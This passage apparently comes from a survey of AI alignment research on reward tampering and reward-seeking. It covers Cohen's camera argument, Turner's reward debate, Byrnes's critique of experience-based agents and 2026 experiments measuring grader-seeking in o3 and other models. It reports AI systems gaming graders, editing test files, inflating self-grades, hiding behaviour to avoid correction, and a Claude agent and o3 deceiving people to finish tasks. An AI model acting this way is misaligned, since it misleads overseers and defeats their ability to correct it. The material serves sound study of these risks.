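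$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}].$$

If the robot expects 10 points from washing up and 1 from cooking, an order to cook comes with a 9-point bonus, so it expects 10 either way. It gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the order. But it also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers such orders, and it might build helpers without that equipment. It would ruin every ingredient in the kitchen if that made the washing-up slightly better, because until the order arrives it gives no weight to what it will want later.

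### Harmful ways of finding out

An agent that can't affect the right answer may still have a strong incentive to learn it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. In the household example, the user's answer is worth only half a point to the robot. If cooking were also worth 10 points, the answer would be worth 5, and the robot would have ten times as much to gain from pressing an unwilling user. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't prevent this, because the interrogation changes only how fast the robot learns.

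An uninfluenceable learning process can also have a bad goal. *Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do the opposite of what the adult wants" and "do what the infant says". A process that never learns is uninfluenceable too. Armstrong adds that nearly any process involving human feedback is riggable, since the agent's actions affect the feedback, and that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits.

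Armstrong gives a deeper reason for this in the discussion below the post. When an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns something, and the person both learns about themselves and forms new preferences. Armstrong thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated, so there is no clear line between manipulating people and helping them work out what they want. A commenter proposed having the AI learn values from labelled examples, in a part of the system that never predicts how its questions will change people's answers, so that it can't plan to use this effect. Armstrong replied that such a system still needs a prior and an update rule, and saw no reason to expect them to be both good and uninfluenceable. Someone has to decide what a given choice reveals, and *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues that the facts alone don't settle this,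 because preferences are not simply facts about the universe.

The objection also limits what assistance games achieve, because they treat the human's wishes as fixed. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* points out that if designers in effect define the right delivery address as whatever the human says when asked, the robot has a reason to force the human to give the easier answer.

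### Rewards that follow the user's feedback

These problems also arise in a less abstract design, which the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that powerful agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human text. Rewards would come from measured signals, which a neural network would combine to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish", exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and these reports would adjust the network. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

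Silver and Sutton think this could make agents safer. They suggest that agents could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust, and that slow processes such as medical studies would hold back reckless progress, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. In a podcast, Silver discussed the well-known story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He said an agent that responded to human distress would change its mix of signals once the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

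How the agent would treat this feedback depends on how it plans for changes to its own reward function, which the sketch doesn't specify. If it judges plans by the present mix of signals and ignores possible changes, it has no reason to influence the user's reports, but it may still fake the signals. If it expects changes and judges plans by the mix it will end up with, its learning is riggable, and it gains by making the user content with signals that are easy to raise. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one can also view the human feedback as a single reward that is the agent's overall objective. On that view, the agent is a reward maximiser whose reward depends on a person it can influence.

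Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align reinforcement learning agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He argues that a capable agent could raise the fitness score by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise, or by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker. At two counts a second, the tracker would record 172,800 steps a day. An agent with the Spanish goal could bribe or threaten the examiner. If satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

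Byrnes doesn't think adjusting the network solves this. He imagines the network setting weights for 100 measured signals and calls the range of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every choice of weights is dangerous, a better way of choosing them doesn't help.

Byrnes supports this claim with examples, not a proof, and invites anyone who disagrees to write down a reward function he can't game. The claim is plausible for a very capable agent, because each signal is a reading that the agent could fake or obtain by force. For weaker agents, feedback may well work as Silver describes. Byrnes expects the usual method, in which programmers switch off a misbehaving agent and change its reward, to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail when agents can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding their behavior.

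A counterfactual version of the design could use the satisfaction the user would have reported if the agent had followed a safe policy. This would remove the agent's reason to force good reports. But the agent would have no direct reason to act on complaints about what it had actually done, which is the feedback Silver relies on in the paperclip story. It could also still put the tracker on the paint shaker.

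Byrnes also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. He accepts that this might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he attributes the difficulty to programmers writing reward functions in code, not in natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward function would be partly learned, but Byrnes expects that agents would still game it, only in different ways. He still thinks a solution probably exists. In *Reward Function Design*, his later guide for researchers, he takes human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless, though nobody yet knows how that part of the brain's reward function works.

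## Whether training by reward produces an agent that wants reward

Byrnes's fitness agent attaches the step tracker to a paint shaker because it wants a high score. Most of the designs described so far are meant to replace or restrain such an agent, but ordinary training might not produce one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent will try to control its own reward, even if the people supplying the reward never make a mistake. Turner's 2022 essay argues instead that reward shapes a policy's behaviour without becoming its goal.

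### The magic box

Cohen and colleagues start with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

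After a while, the agent can explain its past rewards with either a box model, in which its reward equals the number on the box, or a camera model, in which its reward equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit every reward so far, because the camera has only ever seen the box's number. A curious agent can tell them apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, so it drops the box model and starts maximising the number the camera sees.

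The experiment can't favour the box model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Only an explanation even closer to the agent, such as one based on the number stored in its memory, could replace the camera model. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to distinguish a message from what it is about. People send a high reward to indicate that something in the world pleased them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. Ring and Orseau's agent knew about its delusion box from the start, whereas this one discovers by experiment that a sheet of paper works as well.

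Once the agent has the paper in place, it has a reason to keep it there. An asteroid or a person might knock the paper away, and spending more energy can always reduce that risk a little further. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward would still act to reduce that chance to one in ten million. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy they could use. He doesn't expect a far-sighted agent to tamper on a small scale, because people would notice and switch the agent off. It would do better to wait until nobody could stop it.

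An interviewer asked whether designers could prevent this by showing the agent the paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent physically, perhaps through a button. The camera model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data. Enough such complications might make the camera model too implausible for the agent to consider, and Cohen said he would like someone to investigate this.

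### Six assumptions

Cohen listed and defended the assumptions behind the argument in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with explanations of its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally when it is uncertain.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias against the camera model and in favour of the box model.
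4. It can run an experiment to tell the models apart, and the experiment costs little according to both.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, the achievement is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment with the paper. Assumptions 5 and 6 lead from there to an agent that takes control of its reward and that people can't stop.

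A small calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Let $p$ be the agent's probability for the camera model, $\bar r$ its average reward per step from honest work, $m$ the number of steps left and $c$ the total reward it would give up to run the test. If the camera model is right and the agent can control what the camera sees, it can earn 1 per step from then on. The test is worth running if

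$$p\,(1-\bar r)\,m > c.$$

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and the test costs 1 point. With 1,000 steps left, the agent should run the test if it gives the camera model more than a 0.25 per cent chance. That threshold falls to one in 400,000 with a million steps left, and rises to one in two with five steps left. This is why Cohen thinks the argument may not apply to a short-sighted agent.

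Whether assumption 3 holds depends on the agent's surroundings, and Cohen accepts that it would probably fail for an agent that had only played chess. "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. But an agent that does economically useful work has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera model adds little complexity. Even when leaning towards optimism, Cohen gave only a 3 per cent chance that assumption 3 would fail for at least 90 per cent of the advanced agents that developers might run without trying to avoid his assumptions.

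A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay followed the argument as far as tampering but didn't see how the six assumptions alone led to catastrophe. The complaint is partly fair, because the argument also needs the agent to plan over a long period in an environment it doesn't already know, and Cohen states these conditions separately from the list. An agent that cared about only the next hour could satisfy assumptions 5 and 6 and still have no reason to fortify its camera.

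### Designs that keep or remove the test

Cohen rejects current-reward-function optimisation as a solution. He sees no reason for an agent that already knows its reward function to learn a model in which the function can change, so he considers tampering with the function an imaginary problem for agents that plan with a model. Tampering with the function's inputs is still a real problem, because they arrive through something like the camera. In his view, Everitt and colleagues' remedy works only if designers can give the agent a perfect model of the world. This is a little harsh, since they also considered computing reward from a learned model, though designers would then have to interpret that model's beliefs correctly.

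He is more hopeful about agents that can't run the test. One example is an agent that knows it will never see another reward and maximises the reward it would have received. The box model and the camera model then always predict the same observations, so the agent keeps some belief in both and maximises a weighted average of the two. Everitt's version of the counterfactual agent is similar. It learns only from the rewards it would have seen under a safe policy, which presumably never puts paper in front of the camera.

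Suppose such an agent gives each model a probability of one half, and the box reads 0.6. Forging the camera's view and leaving the world as it is would score $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. Forging the view and also making the world as good as possible would score 1. The agent would therefore spend some of its effort protecting the forgery and the rest on what people wanted. Neither aim can dominate the other because both numbers are capped at 1. However, the agent can no longer refine its understanding of its goal as it works.

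### The same argument in assistance games

In an assistance game, the robot learns from a person's behaviour instead of a reward, but it still receives that evidence through a physical channel. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen considers a robot that watches recordings of human actions and tries to work out their purpose. It might conclude that the person acted to bring about good results in the world, or that the person acted to have human-like actions entered into the machine. The data fit the second explanation too, because every action the robot has seen was entered into the machine. A robot that accepted the second explanation would take over the machine to keep such entries coming.

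A robot that believes recordings are the goal wants them for their own sake, so the earlier reason for thinking assistance games were safe from manipulated evidence doesn't apply. That reason assumed the robot wants praise only for what it reveals, in which case it gains nothing by frightening its owner into praising a dirty floor.

Cohen adds that a robot may find the recording explanation less plausible from the start than the camera model, and there is a statistical reason to agree. Suppose an owner could do ten different things and picks up a sock. If she only wanted some human action on record, any of the ten would do, so the probability of her picking up the sock would be one in ten. If she wanted a tidy floor, it would be close to one. After five such choices, the evidence favours the tidy floor by about 100,000 to 1. The recording explanation can fit her choices equally well only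 if it is more specific, for instance that she wants tidying in particular on record. That makes it more complicated, so an agent that favours simple explanations will give it less weight.

Designers of an assistance game also choose the prior over goals, and could try to exclude every goal that concerns recordings. They would have to describe the permitted goals in terms of the world rather than the robot's data, which is hard if the robot learns its own model of the world. A very broad prior is less likely to leave out the true goal, but more likely to include goals about recordings.

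### Turner's three claims

Turner's essay is about a different kind of agent, a network trained with a method such as PPO. He doesn't think that such networks become more like AIXI as they improve. Looking back in 2025, he separated three claims in the essay:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained agent optimises.
- In realistic settings, a reward function doesn't represent a goal.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise their reward signal.

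Textbooks define reinforcement learning as the problem of maximising a numerical signal, and readers wrongly infer that any agent that solves the problem must want the signal. Turner finds this mistake in textbooks and in his own earlier thinking.

The second claim is that reward is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome is. When a designer rewards a robot for picking up trash, the reward determines how training changes the robot's network. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that any agent would want. Designers who accept this would ask which habits of thought each reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise.

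Only the third claim is a prediction about behaviour. It could be false while the other two are true, since an agent might come to want reward even if it does not want it by definition.

### Why a policy might never come to value reward

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever produced the action, such as noticing trash and steering a gripper towards it. The update can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot wasn't having any at the time. In 2022, Turner responded to the question of why the robot wouldn't think about reward early on by asking why a robot trained in a room with blue walls wouldn't come to put trash away for the sake of the walls.

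Later, the robot may become clever enough to predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it again, and that it would end up neglecting the trash. By then, training has made it care about trash, so it judges this future to be bad and leaves the button alone. Dewey similarly argued that his agent wouldn't rewrite its own utility function. But Turner has to assume that training has already given the robot a stable goal other than reward, whereas Dewey could write his agent's goal into a formula.

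Theorems guarantee that some learning methods find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume more thorough exploration than any real agent could manage. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone's brain would eventually force them to cross the world for cocaine, because the drug would produce a very large reward.

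This part of the argument depends on how much training there is. Suppose the cleaning robot has a one-in-a-million chance of covering its lens by accident in each episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that it ever does so is about 1 per cent, so training will probably never strengthen the habit. Over a million episodes, the chance is about 63 per cent. Turner accepts that an early accident would make the robot more likely to repeat it, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

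Another objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

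Cohen answered the comparison with evolution in the interview. He thinks evolution is a slow, unfinished optimiser that has had no time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can test its policy in imagined situations, so it could correct a policy that pursues a proxy for reward before the policy meets a real situation where the proxy and the reward differ. This is a good reply for algorithms that train on imagined experience, but standard PPO doesn't, so it corrects the policy only for situations that occur in training.

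### Believing something about reward and wanting it

Cohen thinks Turner's position is plainly mistaken. His central example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then apply what it has learned. Cohen asked people who shared Turner's view how the agent could succeed without trying to get reward. They replied that, like people, it could start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and adjust them. In Cohen's view, an agent that takes reward as evidence of success and then pursues success is deliberately optimising reward.

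Cohen also thinks that some of the disagreement is verbal. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win. In his terms, such a program has a huge bias in favour of one theory of reward, so it violates assumption 3. Turner's third claim is then that training usually produces this bias. Cohen doubts it because a biased agent would dismiss reasonable theories without evidence, and he expects such dogmatism to make an agent less competent in general.

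The most useful reply came from a commenter on Cohen's essay, who accepted that an advanced agent would work out where its reward comes from but denied that it would therefore want the reward. The commenter imagined a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more intense than any meditation and would change what he cares about. The monk declines them because of what he cares about now. His theory of reward may be perfectly accurate, and it isn't dogmatic of him to refuse to act on it.

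The two arguments concern different kinds of agent. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' paper is a planner that picks actions by predicted reward, so changing its theory of reward also changes its goal. In a trained policy, beliefs about reward may be separate from the goals that drive action, and evidence about a camera could change the beliefs without changing the goals. The experiment with the piece of paper shows that an advanced agent will learn the truth about its reward, but it shows what the agent will then pursue only if the agent was already pursuing reward.

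Cohen replied that nobody needs to know whether an agent wants reward as a terminal goal. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing his motive. An agent that plays for a high score for some deeper reason is still deliberately seeking reward, so the argument still applies to it.

That is correct for an agent that seeks reward by every available means, but an agent's reason for seeking reward determines which means it will use. A person who plays a game because she enjoys it will work hard for a high score, but won't edit the file where the game stores it. Someone who needs the score to win a cash prize might. The two players behave alike until they can edit the file. An agent that seeks reward as a means will also stop once reward no longer serves its purpose, unlike one that wants reward for its own sake. So the distinction matters most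 in the cases Cohen is worried about, where an agent can get the reward without achieving the intended result.

Cohen also argued that Turner's side relies on a false picture of people. He took them to be treating the brain as a pure reinforcement learner and concluding, from people's lack of interest in maximising dopamine, that such learners don't want reward. He objected that people have inborn desires, such as sexual attraction, that appear before any relevant reward. The commenter thought Cohen had misread them, since their account of the brain includes inborn reward circuits and a good deal of learning without reward. Either way, Turner's account of what an update does to a network doesn't depend on how brains work.

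Turner's robot might still take control of its button. His essay quotes Quintin Pope, who developed many of these ideas with him, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. The distinction might matter little to people who lost control of the button, but it would matter to designers, because removing reward from an agent's goal would not prevent this kind of power-seeking.

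### Reward hacking and Turner's 2025 defence

By 2025, language models were often caught cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied that people were using "reward hacking" for two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the grader, such as writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by making its reward function always return the largest possible number. Turner had predicted only that reward optimisation would be rare, and he argued that nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming.

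His main evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024. The experimenters trained Claude on tasks that it could game, at first by flattering the user, and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. By Turner's count, it made the edit in 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was plainly broken.

The low rate counts against the idea that training readily produces models that grab their reward whenever they can. But it is less reassuring if training continues, because at the same rate a run of a million episodes would contain about 240 edits. If each edit brought a very high reward, the mechanism Turner describes would strengthen whatever led to the edits. Turner also recognised that the experiment tests only tampering. A model might choose ordinary actions because they maximise reward, and he knew of no reliable way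 to test for that.

He was wary of drawing strong conclusions from what models write as they reason. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the text it learned from. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

Turner later came to think reward optimisers were more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce one spontaneously. In 2022, he had argued that a robot early in training wouldn't know about reward, so its updates couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have such thoughts. They have also read many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and may come to imitate them. Language models had also turned out easier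 to steer than he had expected, so someone could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to.

He set out what would prove him wrong. A model trained with standard reinforcement learning, and not instructed to maximise reward, would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A model could fall well short of this demanding test and still be dangerous.

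Researchers who replied to Turner online made a version of this point. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 really do want to "solve the task", but that what they count as solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant, and can include tampering with test code. This researcher didn't think o3 would seize its reward signal if it could, but said that if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continued, reinforcement learning might produce capable models that at least partly sought success in training. Those models would be unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimisers.

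Another reply questioned Turner's distinction, citing an AI that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. This looks like an attack on the measurement, though it could also be described as gaming a badly worded instruction. A third participant classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and accepted that there would be borderline cases. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering to include falsifying an input, as the cleaning robot does when it puts a cloth over its lens. At least some of what Turner calls specification gaming is therefore the behaviour that the designs in the earlier sections were meant to prevent. However, one overwritten timer is far from showing that an AI consistently prefers reward to doing the task.

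### Christiano's warning in 2026

Paul Christiano, whose proposals for indirect normativity and approval-directed agents came up earlier, also helped invent the method of training language models from people's ratings. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano began a series of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

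According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and the lectures' host, Geoffrey Hinton, warned that training gives AI an incentive to score well and doesn't teach it to help people. Field herself adds that AI systems are learning to game the grading. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that models can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

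A model that adjusts to its evaluator must have some idea of what the evaluator wants, and must act on it. The trash robot in Turner's example needed no such idea, because its training strengthened habits that had nothing to do with the trainer. But adjusting to the evaluator doesn't show what the model ultimately wants. It might value the high score itself, or it might want to pass the test so that its developers don't change its other goals.

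Christiano's main example has the same ambiguity. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and invented a user who argued that the code was reasonable. This willingness to deceive people to succeed fits the description of o3 as wanting to solve the task at least as well as it fits an agent that wants reward, since nothing in Field's account suggests that the Claude agent tried to reach its own reward signal.

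How long better grading can help depends on which of these is right. If models pursue whatever has earned them high scores, a grader that is harder to fool will teach them better habits. If they want the score itself, a better grader will keep them honest only until they find a way to control it. In *Paul Christiano*, a summary of an interview, Patel (2026) says Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His warning doesn't depend on Cohen being right about reward as a terminal goal, because an agent that deceives people to complete its task is dangerous too. Experimenters have started to give models conflicting beliefs about what their graders and users want, to find out which kind of agent training produces.

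## Measuring reward-seeking in language models

The language models that learned to inflate their own grades in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* may have been seeking reward, or training may only have strengthened a habit that paid. For that experiment, which appeared in November 2025, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes an output more probable if it earned more than the recent average. They compared three versions of the training:

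- Control: the model answered, and its reward was the answer's true score.
- Honest: the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the true score.
- Self-grade: the model's grade was its reward.

The true score of a summary measured its overlap with a reference summary. In the self-grade version, Llama's reward for summaries climbed to about 0.95 while their true score stayed near 0.05, compared with a true score of about 0.20 in the control version. The average grade exceeded the average true score by about 0.92 in the self-grade version and about 0.55 in the honest version, where high grades earned the models nothing. Control over the reward therefore added roughly 0.37 to the inflation. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-graded models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right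 while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its grader at the same time.

Africa and Ting also prove, much as Ring and Orseau did for the delusion box, that an optimal agent would always give itself full marks. But the proof doesn't explain how the trained networks came to inflate their grades. In the self-grade version, a summary's quality didn't affect the reward, so training would have pushed a model towards high grades even if it hadn't learned that grades brought reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four training games, including reward tampering and self-evaluation. These results also don't show whether the models were seeking reward. A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes.

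### Why training can't tell the difference

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran a test of this kind with OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a scoring program during a test or a monitor during deployment. They agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without representing reward.

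Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. The racing boat that circled a lagoon for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might learn to mark every difficult test as "skip" without considering what checks its work. Conversely, a reward-seeker will write good code if it expects its grader to reward that.

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave the same way in training, like the two cleaning robots trained with no cloth within reach. For example, if the grader rewards honest reports of failure, both models report honestly and earn full reward.

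When a model learns the wrong cue, developers usually correct it by varying its training. One game-playing agent, rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Its trainers could fix this by moving the coin. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward wherever the coin is, so moving the coin would not correct it. If the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker may even earn more than a model that does what its developers intended.

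Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved late in training) for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this in writing and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about graders.

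Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants isn't a reliable test of reward-seeking, because the model may recognise the test. One model sided with the users against the stated grader because it thought graders would reward siding with users. In a simple count of how often the model sided with the stated grader, this would have looked like evidence against reward-seeking.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

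To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on invented news articles, memos, textbooks and other documents that treat a false claim as true. The claims concerned coding style, such as whether graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, or the longer for-loops that do the same job. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated that behaviour.

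An early version of the experiment failed because it gave a model a belief about only one party's preferences. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

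The final version therefore sets the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, while the other party $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs in which a copy uses $f$, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, however often it used comprehensions. A model that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

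A difference in percentage points can understate a strong effect when a model already uses a feature nearly always or nearly never. Højmark and colleagues therefore use differences in log-odds when averaging over several features, converting each rate $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is 0.41, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent is 0.70 because it halves the number of exceptions.

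The two features besides comprehensions were the choice of single or double quotation marks and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The parties were an OpenAI grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should have little influence on a coding model. Each party's side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the amount of text favoured neither side.

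### Checking the measure on known models

A measure of reward-seeking should give the right answer for models whose motives are already known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model whom to please, kept the transcripts in which it did so, had it rewrite its reasoning as if it had chosen this goal itself, and trained it on the rewritten transcripts.

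On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. The user-pleasing version gave weaker results, and on three of the four sets of tasks it slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and their other checks showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Its gaps had still shifted towards users compared with the original model's.

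A stronger check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The models could pass these tasks by editing the test files, and both had learned to do so. Averaged over the three conflicts involving the grader, the gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

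The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the reward-hacking models weren't just repeating a trick they had learned. Learning to cheat on tests seems to have made them more responsive to graders' preferences in general, even on something as trivial as how to build a list. These models provide better evidence than the three versions trained for the purpose, which may have learned only a superficial pattern from a fairly small amount of data.

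### Results from OpenAI's o3

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a training run meant to make o3 more capable, which included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved moral temptations, such as falsifying a compliance report or disabling a monitor, but here the researchers scored only the style of the code.

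Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so training didn't just make o3 respond more strongly to anything it had read about people's preferences. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend.

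Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The model then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

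| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading about a grader that rewards finishing the task, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. Only the opposite documents made it honest. They also described a leadership that wanted the task finished, so the model kept its promise against its developer's supposed wishes. A similar difference, small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, appeared when the models had to choose between falsifying regulatory reports and facing bad consequences.

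In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that it couldn't finish, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and planned what it called "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, but the rates in the table don't depend on it.

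The result is worrying for anyone who tests models for honesty. If the late checkpoint believed its grader rewarded honesty, it would break its promise only 9 per cent of the time and look fairly trustworthy. Its developers could then deploy it in a setting where it believed only results counted. More training against dishonesty might not help if it mainly taught the model when graders check for it.

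But breaking the promise also finished the task, so this experiment can't show that the model would choose reward over finishing it. The coding-style experiments separate the two better, because a program works equally well with either kind of quotation mark.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This last result suggests that the representation affected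 what the model did, though awareness of a grader isn't by itself reward-seeking.

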